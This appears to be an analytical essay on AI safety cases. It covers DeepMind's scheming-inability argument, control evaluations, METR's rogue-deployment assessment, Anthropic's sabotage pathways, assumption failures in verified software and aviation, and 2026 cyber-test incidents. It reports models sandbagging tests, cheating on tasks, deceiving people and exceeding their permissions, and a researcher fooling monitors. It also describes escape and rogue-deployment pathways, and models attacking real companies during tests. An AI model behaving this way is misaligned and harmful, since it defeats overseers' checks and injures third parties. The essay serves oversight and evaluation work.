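In 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case for using Gemini 2.5 Pro inside the company. It was meant to show that the model could not cause severe harm even if its goals conflicted with those of its developers. The external reviewers who examined it in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describe an argument with two premises:

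- To cause severe harm, a misaligned model needs both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

Stealth is the ability to act against overseers without their noticing. Situational awareness is knowledge of what the model is and how people are using it, together with the ability to apply that knowledge. With H for severe harm, T for stealth and W for situational awareness, the argument runs

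H → (T and W)
not T, or not W
therefore not H.

The logic is valid, and it spares DeepMind the harder task of proving that the model's goals are good. It also looks robust, because DeepMind could be wrong about one ability and still reach the right conclusion. Suppose an overseer is 90% sure that the model lacks stealth and 90% sure that it lacks situational awareness. If the two doubts are independent, the chance that it has both is 1%.

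But some reasons for doubt apply to both sets of tests. A model that recognised the tests could deliberately do badly on all of them, which researchers call sandbagging, and the chance that it has both abilities could then be as high as 10%. The overseer may also doubt that harm requires both abilities. Another 10% for that doubt puts the upper limit on the risk at about 11% if the doubts about the two sets of tests are independent, and 19% if they share a cause.

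The reviewers give examples of how a model could do harm with only stealth or only situational awareness. A stealthy model without situational awareness might find all the information it needs in the text its users give it. A model with situational awareness but no stealth might persuade staff to relax their oversight, or do harm openly if the staff approve of its actions. The reviewers recommend showing that the model has neither ability. DeepMind could then rely on the weaker claim that harm requires at least one of the abilities, which is more likely to be true than the claim that it requires both.

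### Does severe harm need stealth?

DeepMind based the high threshold for stealth on a comparison with employees. It reasoned that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over the company, so an AI under similar oversight would need similar skill. It described its evidence as "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found no formal threat modelling or worked examples in the paper and consider the reasoning an intuitive analogy.

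They offer two counterexamples. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. Neither disaster required skill at concealment. At both companies, a harmful change went through a privileged channel and ordinary controls didn't stop it.

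CrowdStrike is the better example because Knight Capital's losses fall below the reviewers' threshold for severe harm, roughly $1 billion in losses or 100 deaths from a single incident. The reviewers chose this threshold themselves because DeepMind had not defined severe harm. Both cases were accidents, and DeepMind could reply that a scheming model can't count on such luck. But DeepMind claims in the safety case that humans under default oversight cannot cause severe harm, with no exception for mistakes. It is also hard to see why reviewers who miss a harmful change made by accident would catch the same change made on purpose.

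The evidence that harm needs situational awareness is also weak. DeepMind cites expert consensus and two works in support. The reviewers think these works support the view that situational awareness matters for safety and comes in degrees, but don't establish that a "basic" level is the right threshold. One of the works also discusses alignment failures that don't require situational awareness. The reviewers add that a model could cause severe harm with neither ability if, for example, an employee gave it far more access than its task required.

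DeepMind had anticipated much of this criticism. The reviewers list twenty defeaters, and they credit DeepMind with having already raised ten of them. Several concern the comparison with employees:

- A model might have some other superhuman skill, such as writing code too complex for people to understand.
- It might act faster than people can respond, or have so many opportunities for harm that it needs less stealth.
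- Companies might oversee AI less closely than staff, because it produces too much code to review or because oversight costs money.

DeepMind still expected the case to hold in the near future. It didn't estimate how likely each doubt was to be correct or explain why the remaining risk was acceptable.

The reviewers also called the case's tests thoughtful and DeepMind's decision to publish them commendable, and they found the argument unusually explicit compared with most public justifications for deploying a frontier model. They attributed its gaps to the state of the field rather than to DeepMind. They couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or meant it only as research, and they judged it by the stricter standard for a deployment decision. Their six-person team spent about four person-months on the review and had little contact with DeepMind, so DeepMind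 may have had answers to some of their questions.

### What failing a test shows

DeepMind used five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness as evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks both abilities. The reviewers found that only two of the stealth tests meaningfully support DeepMind's claim, and that two others are weak evidence against it. In one of those two, current models swayed people's decisions without detection 35–56% of the time. Nine of the eleven situational-awareness tests measure essentially the same ability, so the reviewers count about three distinct tests.

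| | Stealth | Situational awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tests | 5 | 11 |
| Reviewers' count of useful or distinct tests | 2 | About 3 |
| Support for "the model does poorly on these tests" | Moderate | Moderate |
| Support for "the model lacks the ability in real use" | Weak | Weak |

The ratings in the table depend on how much more likely the results would be if the claim were true than if it were false. The reviewers gave no probabilities because they thought any numbers would be too subjective, but an invented example shows what weak support means. Suppose a model without the ability would fail the tests 95% of the time, and a model that has the ability in real use would still fail them 60% of the time. An overseer that started with even odds and then saw the model fail would be only about 61% confident that the model lacks the ability.

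One reason a capable system might fail DeepMind's tests is that they mostly covered the language model alone. The reviewers drew up a plausible internal deployment with eleven components, and the tests covered one of them. In deployment, the model could read much about its situation in instructions and stored notes instead of having to work it out. Software that links many harmless-looking actions could also make a harmful result harder to notice.

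A model that has the ability in question may also fail a test for other reasons, such as lacking persistence or being bad at using the tools provided. DeepMind acknowledged that better supporting software could improve its results, that its tests might be too hard or too specific, and that it had compared the model with only a few people, whose scores varied widely. The tests record only what a model did, so they can't distinguish a model that is unaware of its situation from one that is aware but chose not to act on it.

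Sandbagging also makes the argument circular. The test results are reliable only if the model can't deceive its testers, which is close to what the stealth tests are supposed to establish. The reviewers point out that a sufficiently stealthy model would by definition defeat a test for stealth. Such tests therefore become less reliable as models become more capable, even though the more capable models are the ones that most need testing.

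### Abilities that developers want to improve

DeepMind limited its case to Gemini 2.5 Pro and its immediate successors within four months. The reviewers consider this limit too informal because no measurable condition would end the case early. They also worry that developers are working on the abilities that the case assumes are missing. An agent that understands its situation can do more work by itself. Stealth draws on planning and creativity, and deception requires understanding what other people believe, which is useful even in ordinary conversation.

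This makes inability different from most other trusted facts. A company that relies on its model's poor planning also employs people to improve that planning, whereas nobody there has a reason to put networking hardware back once someone has removed it from a machine. In *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, the blogger thezvi recounts that Google DeepMind reported gains over Gemini 3 Pro in its misalignment tests, including some impressive results, but judged Gemini 3.1 Pro too inconsistent to reach the threshold. Inconsistency is a weak basis for excluding a scenario, since developers work hard to make their models reliable.

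The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* describes the company's approach to misalignment as exploratory and sets no criteria for how much of this risk it would accept. The April 2026 version includes a single capability level that covers both stealth and situational awareness. DeepMind evidently still considers both abilities worth tracking, despite any weaknesses in the 2025 argument.

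### Presuming that the model is hostile

The reviewers noticed that DeepMind presents its case as an inability argument but relies on human oversight to set the threshold for stealth. To that extent it is a control argument, which depends on the safeguards as well as the model. If the oversight is weaker than DeepMind assumed, a model could do harm even if its stealth falls below the threshold.

A control evaluation examines the safeguards directly. Testers put an opponent in the model's place, which may be the model itself under instructions to misbehave, or a person. They then measure how often the opponent causes harm before the safeguards stop it. The result is a conditional claim of the form

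if the opponent has at most knowledge I and abilities C, then the chance of undetected harm is at most r.

This is an assume-guarantee claim in which the limits I and C are the assumption and the bound r is the guarantee. Each limit is a trusted fact about the real model. For example, testers might not tell the opponent what the monitor looks for, might allow it only one attempt, or might prevent it from communicating with other copies of itself. If the real model has any of these advantages, the measured r doesn't apply to it.

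Testers can make a safety claim apply more widely by giving the test opponent more information or other advantages than they believe the model has. The claim then relies on a weaker assumption about the model's limits, which is more likely to be true. A safeguard that stops a well-informed opponent should usually also stop a poorly informed one. But a human expert playing the opponent isn't stronger than an AI in every respect, since an AI can work faster and in many copies at once.

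Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, shows how much can depend on one estimate of ability. Testers told the model to complete a hidden side task while appearing to work only on its main one. It succeeded 18% of the time when it could reason in text that a monitor read, and 16% of the time without such reasoning. Anthropic infers that if the model had a real hidden goal and similar skill, it would very probably be caught. That is reasonable for a plan with many steps, because three independent steps that each succeed 18% of the time would all succeed only about 0.6% of the time, but a plan with one decisive step would succeed nearly one time in five.

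The 18% is also not a firm limit on the model's ability. Anthropic tried several prompts but didn't train the model specifically for the task, and concedes that the model might do better in other circumstances. A second test covered misbehaviour too rare to show up in testing. Anthropic had no confidence in the results because the test was so poorly suited to bringing out the model's ability. Anthropic also considers sandbagging harder to rule out on sabotage tests than on mathematics and programming, where training rewarded good performance. A control evaluation that uses the model itself as the opponent therefore depends on an inability argument for its estimate of C.

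METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models and the risks they pose, describes a test of Anthropic's monitoring software in its *Progress Report* (2026). A METR researcher spent several weeks inside the company, taking the place of an AI model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. Monitors that could also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the researcher almost immediately. METR concluded that current models would find the monitors very hard to defeat, because the models have to write out their reasoning on difficult tasks.

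The same exercise thus supports opposite conclusions, depending on whether the opponent can plan in private. METR, which had information about the models' architectures, states that the most capable model at each of the four companies it studied could not carry out long chains of reasoning without written text. But short plans may need little writing. Anthropic estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, without written reasoning, could solve half of the mathematics problems that take people about two or three minutes. The estimate for GPT-6 Astra later in 2026 was several times longer. The comparison is rough because the estimates use different sets of tasks, but an overseer shouldn't assume that a monitoring result from early 2026 still holds for a later model.

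### Means, motive and opportunity

METR used such evidence in a wider assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers agents that the companies used internally between 16 February and 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and private information about how staff used and monitored them.

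METR wanted to know whether these agents could start a rogue deployment, a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It divided the question into means (what harmful actions the agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether they could succeed despite the safeguards). As in DeepMind's argument, the harm requires several conditions to hold together, so the absence of any one would rule it out. METR could not completely rule out a rogue deployment.

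- **Means.** The agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, provided progress was cheap to check. They were significantly weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an adversary. METR drew on six benchmarks, eight open-ended tasks and information from the companies.
- **Motive.** On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions in order to finish the work or appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.
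- **Opportunity.** Monitoring caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but its quality varied, and METR's test at Anthropic had shown that a person could get past it.

METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments but lacked the means to make them highly robust. METR explains in the *Progress Report* that the agents could not hide a large rogue deployment from an active investigation or keep one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

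This answer is more informative than a yes or no. In DeepMind's argument, a model either can scheme or cannot, although the ability might be partial. METR excludes only the more robust deployments, and only if the company investigates and makes the shutdown a priority. Otherwise, the lack of means that METR identified may not be enough. An overseer who relies on METR's conclusion must therefore also trust that someone would notice a small deployment and respond forcefully.

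The conclusion applies only to agents inside the four companies. It doesn't cover customers' use of the same models, other developers, or harm that an agent might do during work its employer had authorised. METR also acknowledges limits to its independence. Any company could withdraw without explanation before approving the release of its private information, and could redact or anonymise that information. METR generally noted redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly supported nor especially relevant. However, the companies had no right to approve the public report, and METR considers this an improvement on earlier arrangements.

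METR expected its finding to go out of date quickly. It predicted that the plausible robustness of rogue deployments would increase substantially "in the coming months", and tentatively planned a similar assessment for late 2026. It published the report in May, two months after the assessment window closed. In July, before any repeat was due, several AI tests ran in environments that were less isolated than their developers believed, as a later section describes. An overseer in December 2026 can use METR's method, but needs new evidence before trusting that agents still lack the means for a robust rogue deployment.

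### Eight pathways that stand for the rest

Anthropic examined a similar danger for a single model. It defines sabotage as a model using its access inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions in ways that raise the risk of a later catastrophe. Nobody could list every way this might happen, so Anthropic chose eight pathways. It considers them "sufficiently representative", meaning that a strong case against each would give reasonably high assurance against catastrophic risk overall.

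Anthropic's argument also has parts that correspond to means, motive and opportunity. Anthropic argues that its training is unlikely to produce a model with consistent dangerous goals, that its tests found no such goals, and that Claude Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide them. It adds that the model is too weak at reasoning without text and at carrying out long plans to get past the company's safeguards. It then rates how much its argument about each pathway depends on the model's lack of dangerous goals and how much on monitoring. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) gives a separate verdict on each pathway.

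| Pathway | Harmful acts needed | Reassurance from lack of motive | Reassurance from monitoring | METR's view of "low risk" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widespread poor work on safety research | Many, simple | Strong | Weak | Mostly agrees |
| Targeted sabotage of safety research | Few, complex | Moderate | Moderate | Agrees |
| Hidden weaknesses in code | Few, complex | Moderate | Moderate | Agrees |
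| Corrupting future models' training data | Moderate number and complexity | Strong | Moderate | Mostly agrees |
| Escaping and operating independently | Few, complex | Moderate | Moderate | Agrees |
| Lasting rogue deployment inside Anthropic | Moderate number, complex | Moderate | Weak | Agrees |
| Sabotage at other AI developers | Varied | Moderate | Moderate | Agrees |
| Influencing government decisions | Many, moderately complex | Strong | Weak | Mostly agrees |

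METR's reservations concern the three pathways for which Anthropic relies most on the model's lack of motive. METR thought the tests for dangerous goals were not sensitive enough to provide strong assurance, partly because the model might recognise them as tests. It also listed misbehaviour that those tests had missed. On one of METR's sets of long programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of runs. METR was "uncertain" about the claim that the model couldn't hide misaligned goals, though it agreed that the overall risk was very low but not negligible. It would have been less confident without several weeks of public use free of major incidents.

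A trusted fact such as "no network" removes scenarios because they supposedly can't occur. Anthropic accepts that pathways missing from its representative list can occur, but argues that similar safeguards would address them. This is closer to the copper canister example, except that the analyst there knew which loads were worse. No such ordering exists for the ways an AI might cause a catastrophe, and Anthropic doesn't believe anyone deeply understands their full range. It claims only that the eight pathways, together with others that have similar risk factors and safeguards, cover the vast majority of the relevant risk.

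METR agreed that low risk on all eight pathways would indicate low risk overall. This is useful outside support, but it is still a judgement about unexamined cases. The choice of pathways has also changed. Anthropic's earlier pilot report on Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic, 2025) assessed nine pathways, including one about leaks that would damage Anthropic itself. An overseer can test a list like this by looking for a serious pathway that the existing safeguards would not address. If there is one, the list isn't representative, however strong the argument that its eight pathways are low risk.

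The list also can't make up for weak evidence about ability. Claude Opus 4.6 did so well on most of Anthropic's automated tests of AI research skill that the tests no longer helped to rule out dangerous levels of autonomy. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey in which none of 16 employees thought the model could be made to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. METR points out that three of them had first said this was likely and two had said it was already possible, and that all five changed their answers after a follow-up. METR worried that the follow-up might have pressured them, and asked for specific, testable predictions about which long tasks the model could not do.

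Anthropic's report better explains when its conclusions might stop holding. It lists events that would cast doubt on them, including a score above 60% on the hidden-task test, a competitive new model that does dramatically more of its reasoning outside readable text, and a new model trained with at least five times as many rounds of trial-and-error learning. These conditions are more useful than DeepMind's four-month period because they can end reliance on the argument as soon as the model changes.

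The last condition matters because Anthropic partly infers the new model's safety from experience with its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.5. This resembles the induction that made circular assume-guarantee reasoning sound. If each model is only slightly more capable than the one before, people can check it with methods already tried on a model too weak to deceive them. The argument fails if the step between models is too large. METR, which had private information about the changes in training, thought those changes were already significant enough that Opus 4.5's behaviour gave no strong assurance about its successor.

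METR also asked for the condition that no other major AI developer use a Claude model at scale with weaker safeguards than Anthropic's. The same concern about weaker safeguards applies to any company that builds a coding agent on a model it has bought. Anthropic reports that it does not monitor outside use for sabotage, beyond providing ordinary channels for reporting problems. The coding agent's overseer could use Anthropic's evidence about the model's abilities and goals, but would need a separate argument for the safeguards on the machine where the agent runs.

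## How false assumptions defeated proved software and engineered systems

Researchers and accident investigators have traced several failures of conventional systems to trusted facts that were false. Servers with machine-checked proofs have crashed, a rocket broke up on its first flight, and two airliners crashed, killing everyone on board. Each failure happened in circumstances that the engineers' checks had left out.

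### Sixteen bugs in three proved systems

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) looked for bugs in three research prototypes of distributed systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. In such systems, several servers keep copies of the same data and must stay consistent even if one crashes. Each prototype came with a proof that a computer had checked step by step. The proofs covered the protocol (the rules by which the servers coordinate) and the code that carries it out, but not the thin layer of code that connects this proved part to the network and the disk.

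The researchers read the code, tested the systems with duplicated messages and failed disk operations, and checked whether a bug in one system also occurred in the others. They looked specifically for protocol bugs for more than eight months and found none, but they found 16 bugs elsewhere.

| Where the bug was | Bugs | Example of a false assumption | Detected by the researchers' toolkit |
|---|---|---|---|
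| Specification | 2 | The written requirements forbid carrying out a request twice | 1 |
| Verification tools | 3 | The tools report an error if the prover crashes | 2 |
| Connecting layer | 11 | A whole request arrives in one read | 10 |

The last example comes from Verdi. Clients send requests to a Verdi server over TCP, the standard internet protocol that delivers data complete and in order but doesn't mark where one message ends and the next begins. A single read may therefore return only part of a request. The connecting layer was written on the assumption that one read always returned the whole request. When a read returned only a fragment, the layer tried to decode it anyway, and the resulting error crashed the server. The proof was still valid because it applied only if the server received complete requests. The fix is to store incoming data until the whole request has arrived.

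Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates over UDP, a protocol that can lose or duplicate messages. A duplicated update could overwrite newer data, and a lost one might never reach some clients. The developers replied that the guarantee holds if the network behaves as the proof assumes, which is true but of little help to someone running Chapar on a real network.

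The bugs in the verification tools could have hidden any other error. If IronFleet's prover crashed, the program that managed the checking reported success, even for code that asserted something false. The copy of the prover supplied with IronFleet did crash, because its developers had packaged it with incompatible libraries.

A proof can also be correct but establish less than people think. IronFleet filters out duplicate requests, but its specification doesn't require it to. Fonseca and colleagues switched the filter off by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. The developers already knew about the gap and did not consider it a bug, though they added a code comment clarifying it. *SoK* (2026), a survey of verification in cryptography, warns that a proof of a misstated theorem passes the checker "while establishing nothing".

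The specifications, connecting layers and auxiliary tools typically came to a few hundred lines of code, a tiny fraction of the unproved code that the proofs relied on. Fonseca and colleagues therefore built a toolkit that tests these parts and skips the proved code. It detects 13 of the 16 bugs, which shows that the bugs were easy to catch once somebody tested the right places. Because the toolkit was designed after those bugs were found, this figure can't be used to estimate what share of unknown bugs it would find. One of the three it misses is a crash in code generated from Verdi's proved part. The proof didn't cover memory use, and the code ran out of memory when another server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind.

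Fonseca and colleagues caution against generalizing from 16 bugs in three systems, and they can't tell how many bugs they missed. All three systems were research prototypes. But the researchers did not pick them for having failed, and each one rested on at least one false assumption.

### Proofs mostly worked where they applied

For comparison, Fonseca and colleagues sampled a year of bug reports from four widely used distributed systems that had no proofs. Of the 555 bugs, 12 were in the protocols, with at least one in each system. They warn against comparing total bug counts, because the unproved systems are much larger and have far more users. The absence of protocol bugs in the proved systems is still impressive, since such protocols are notoriously hard to implement. But protocol bugs made up only about 2% of the sample, while about 70% were in data storage and management tools, which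 the proofs of the three prototypes mostly didn't address.

Fonseca and colleagues attribute the result to redundancy. In ordinary software, one programming mistake is enough to cause a failure. Proved code fails in a way the proof was supposed to exclude only if the code contains a mistake and the specification or tools contain another that happens to hide it.

Later tests have found much the same pattern. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a test of lean-zip, a file-compression program that ten AI agents wrote and proved correct in Lean, a language for writing programs and proofs. One of its theorems states that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. The blogger had Claude run a fuzzer, a tool that runs a program on many unusual inputs. In 105 million runs, it found no memory errors in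 the proved code, but it found one in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program relies on. It also found a crash in the part of lean-zip that reads archive files, about which nobody had proved anything.

*The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) reports that in nine years the developers of HACL*, a cryptography library used in Firefox and Linux, twice found errors in its specifications. Users more often found bugs in the unproved connecting code, which is about 1,800 lines long, compared with 135,000 lines generated from proved code.

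The boundary between verified and unverified code is less clear in libcrux, a newer library from Bhargavan's company. Bhargavan wrote in February 2026 that nobody had found a bug in its verified code. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) lists thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library. Nine were in unverified code, but the paper's June revision, which came after Bhargavan's statement, places the other four in the verified specification and proof code, including a wrong constant and a false proof. Some of the disagreement may be about whether a wrong specification counts as a bug in verified code, but users get wrong results in either case.

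Checking tools can also contain errors. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) reports that fuzzing exposed errors in major commercial tools that chip designers trust enough to approve hardware designs. In September 2026, Lean accepted a short, false "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem, a famous result whose real proof is very long. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) explains that Lean's logical definition of one text function and its compiled code gave different results on an extreme input. The false proof used both versions to derive a contradiction, from which any statement can be proved. It worked only because it took the compiler as trusted. Lean's kernel, the small core that checks proofs, was not at fault, and Lean lists the compiler assumption when a user asks which axioms a theorem uses.

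Developers can reduce such risks by proving more of the system. MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems*, a set of lecture notes on the Fonseca paper, estimates that covering the application, the tools and the operating system would take an "incredible amount of work". AI is making that work easier. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. A proof about compiled code doesn't rely on the compiler being correct, but it still relies on the specification, the checker and the hardware.

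### Ariane 5: an exclusion that saved computing time

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up on 4 June 1996, about 30 seconds after lift-off. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to an unprotected calculation in the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's position and movement. The system's software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4.

The software converted several large-format numbers into 16-bit integers, which can't exceed 32,767. A number above that limit would cause an error. The engineers could protect a conversion by adding code to handle such a number, but that would add to the computer's workload, which they had capped at 80%. They therefore analysed every operation that might fail and identified seven variables at risk. They protected four but not the other three, which they reasoned were either physically limited or had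 a large margin of safety.

One of the three values depended on the rocket's horizontal velocity. On Ariane 4, that value could not reach the limit while the software was calculating it. Ariane 5 followed a different path and built up horizontal velocity five times as fast, so the value exceeded the limit and caused an error.

The engineers had thus deliberately excluded a failure, for a practical reason, after analysing every relevant operation. Partners at several contractual levels agreed to the decision. But the Board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to analyse the unprotected variables, and the partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification. The code did not include the reason for leaving the variables unprotected, and the large volume of project documents made the assumption hard for outside reviewers to find.

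The error led to the loss of the rocket because of two other decisions. The specification required the unit to shut down after any error, because its designers were thinking of random hardware faults, which a backup can handle. The backup ran identical software and had failed for the same reason about a twentieth of a second earlier. The main computer then read diagnostic data from the failed unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened.

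The calculation was also useless by then. It helped to align the unit before launch, and it kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off only because of an Ariane 4 requirement. Keeping it running allowed a quick restart after a late pause in the countdown, which the Ariane programme had used once, in 1989. Ariane 5 didn't need this feature, but the developers kept it so that the two rockets could share software. If they had switched the calculation off at lift-off, the false assumption would have done no harm.

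The project had two good chances to discover the problem. The supplier tested the unit rigorously, in some respects beyond the conditions expected on Ariane 5, but never with Ariane 5's trajectory. The Board concluded that a ground test with simulated signals for that trajectory would have exposed the fault. The project also simulated many complete flights. It had first intended to include the real units in these simulations, but in 1992 it decided to use software models instead, partly because it considered the units already qualified. The Board accepted the technical arguments for this decision but thought it risky to treat earlier qualification, or use on Ariane 4, as proof that the units would work in the new rocket. When investigators later ran the real software with the actual trajectory, it failed just as it had in flight.

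The Board recommended that engineers identify every implicit assumption in the flight software and check it against the limits of the equipment. It also recommended that they give the documents justifying the code as much attention as the code.

### The 737 MAX: an assumption about pilots

The trusted fact in the Boeing 737 MAX case was about people. The new aircraft had larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they tended to push its nose up. Boeing added an automatic function called MCAS, which moved the stabilizer on the tail to push the nose down when a single sensor indicated that the aircraft was flying at too steep an angle to the air.

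A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. On both flights, the left sensor gave a false high reading and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. In *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, examined how Boeing had assessed this danger.

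Boeing had not overlooked the possibility that MCAS might activate by mistake. It rated that hazard as "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic", because it expected pilots to deal with the problem. The rating mattered because it determined the safety requirements the design had to meet. Boeing's assessment included four assumptions:

- Pilots would readily recognise the problem and could counter it by moving the controls in the normal way, without a special procedure.
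- They would not need exceptional skill or strength.
- They would act immediately to relieve the extra force on the controls.
- They would follow the emergency procedures they had memorised.

These assumptions were standard at Boeing and agreed with guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). In its flight-test guide, the FAA tells manufacturers to assume that pilots will act immediately to reduce such forces.

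Boeing also tested the pilots' response to unintended MCAS activation. In a flight simulator, it moved the stabilizer as MCAS would have. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the controls become heavier and noticed the nose dropping. But Boeing did not simulate the sensor fault that could cause the movement, because it wanted to study the pilots' response whatever the cause.

In the accidents, besides activating MCAS, the false reading set off the stick shaker, a device that vibrates the control column to warn that the aircraft may stall. It also caused alerts that the two sides of the cockpit disagreed about airspeed and altitude. Both crews had to deal with all of this shortly after take-off. On the Lion Air flight, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about six minutes, and the crew countered it fully until the last few times. The Ethiopian crew appear to have used the switches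 that disconnect the stabilizer's motor, but the aircraft was still pointing nose-down and they had to keep pulling on the controls. Shortly before impact, the switches were apparently no longer in the disconnected position, and MCAS moved the stabilizer again.

Another crew had flown the Lion Air aircraft the day before with the same sensor fault and landed safely. The captain disconnected the motor, reconnected it, saw the problem return almost at once and disconnected it again. So recovery was possible, but even this crew countered several MCAS movements before disconnecting the motor. The NTSB concluded that the responses on all three flights differed and that none matched Boeing's assumptions. Its report relied on preliminary accident findings and, according to an NTSB press release, doesn't analyse the pilots' actions.

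The simulator tests gave evidence about how pilots respond when the stabilizer moves and little else goes wrong, but safety depended on how they respond when a sensor failure moves the stabilizer and also triggers many warnings. The same fault created the danger and made the expected response less likely, so an assessment that treated the sensor fault and a slow response as independent would underestimate the risk.

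The NTSB asked the FAA to require Boeing to consider all the alerts that might accompany such a failure, and to make other manufacturers do the same. It also called for better ways to validate assumptions about pilots. A joint study by the FAA and the industry had already reported in 2002 that these were lacking.

### Why nobody corrected the assumptions in time

| System | Trusted fact | Support for it | Why the error survived |
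|---|---|---|---|
| Verdi | One read returns a whole request | None recorded | The connecting layer was outside the proof |
| Ariane 5 | A value related to velocity stays within range | Reasoning that held for Ariane 4 | The specification omitted the new trajectory, so no test used it |
| 737 MAX | Pilots respond promptly and correctly | FAA guidance and simulator tests | The tests left out the other effects of a sensor fault |

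Verdi's assumption was probably the easiest to overlook, because short requests usually arrive whole. Nobody had to decide to ignore requests that arrive in pieces. On Ariane 5, people agreed to exclude a case, which may have made the question look settled. The 737 MAX assumption had the most support of the three, from both official guidance and tests. After deciding to extend MCAS in 2016, Boeing reassessed the hazard in a simulator and kept the same rating, but the new test left out the same conditions as the old one.

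More work on the scenarios already included would not have prevented any of these failures. A better proof of Verdi's protocol would still have assumed complete requests, and further tests on Ariane 4's trajectory would still have passed. With less work, someone could have sent Verdi a request in two pieces, run the Ariane unit with Ariane 5's trajectory, or fed a false sensor reading into the 737 simulator. The first two tests would have revealed the errors. The third would at least have shown how pilots coped with the alerts, though a few pilots who expect a test may perform better than a crew on an ordinary flight.

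These cases can't show how often trusted facts turn out to be false, because investigators study rockets and airliners that crash and seldom report on an exclusion that works. Ariane 4 flew with the same unprotected variable and never had this failure, so the exclusion had been sound on that rocket. The engineers' mistake was relying on particular facts without checking them in the conditions of use. They still had reason to exclude some scenarios, since the Ariane computer had limited capacity and no aircraft maker can test every possible pilot response.

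These systems, like those at CrowdStrike and Knight Capital, failed without anyone working against their safeguards. A hostile AI agent could deliberately search for a false assumption. Fonseca and colleagues point out that the correctness of verification tools matters even more if the programmer is an adversary. AI agents already write programs together with their proofs, as they did for lean-zip. An overseer who relies on such a proof should therefore check the specification and the listed assumptions independently of the agent that wrote them.

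## AI tests in 2026 where the assumed isolation did not hold

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, each reported that AI agents had targeted real people or organisations during tests of the agents' hacking skills. Anthropic and OpenAI had assumed that the agents could not reach the internet. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access and trusted them not to misuse it.

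In each of these tests, an agent has to break into a practice system, often to retrieve a hidden piece of data. Testers switch off the filters that normally stop a released model from helping with a cyberattack, so that they can measure everything the model can do. Anthropic acknowledges that this is safe only if the test environment contains the agent, so the guarantee that the attacks harm nobody depends on that assumption.

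### A connection that neither company knew about

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own records, and on 30 July it published the results in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model could have obtained internet access and found three incidents, which involved six runs and affected three organisations. All three occurred in test environments from Irregular, an outside company. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the machines had a live internet connection that neither company knew about.

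Anthropic had also told the models in every prompt that they were in a simulation with no internet access. The overseers wrongly believed this too, so they had no reason to plan for an attack on a real company. They did not check every connection beforehand or watch the logs closely enough during the tests, and Anthropic later said that doing so could have prevented the incidents. The models likewise ruled out real targets, because if there was no internet access, anything they could reach had to be part of the exercise, however realistic it looked. The prompts also set no limits on where to search for the hidden data.

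Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of its fictional target, and in four runs it obtained passwords and access to a database of real records. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository, and 15 real systems installed it within about an hour. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. The models differed in how they responded to evidence that their targets were real, and Anthropic later replayed parts of each run to see how stable those responses were.

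| Model | Response to evidence that the target was real | Result of later replays |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Accepted that the company was real, assumed it was part of the exercise and continued | Attacked significantly less often when given signs that nobody had authorised the attack |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Suspected that the internet was real, argued itself back into a simulation and continued | Often admitted that the target might be real, but mostly continued unless told so outright |
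| Unreleased research model | Concluded that the target was real and stopped | Continued the attack in most replays |

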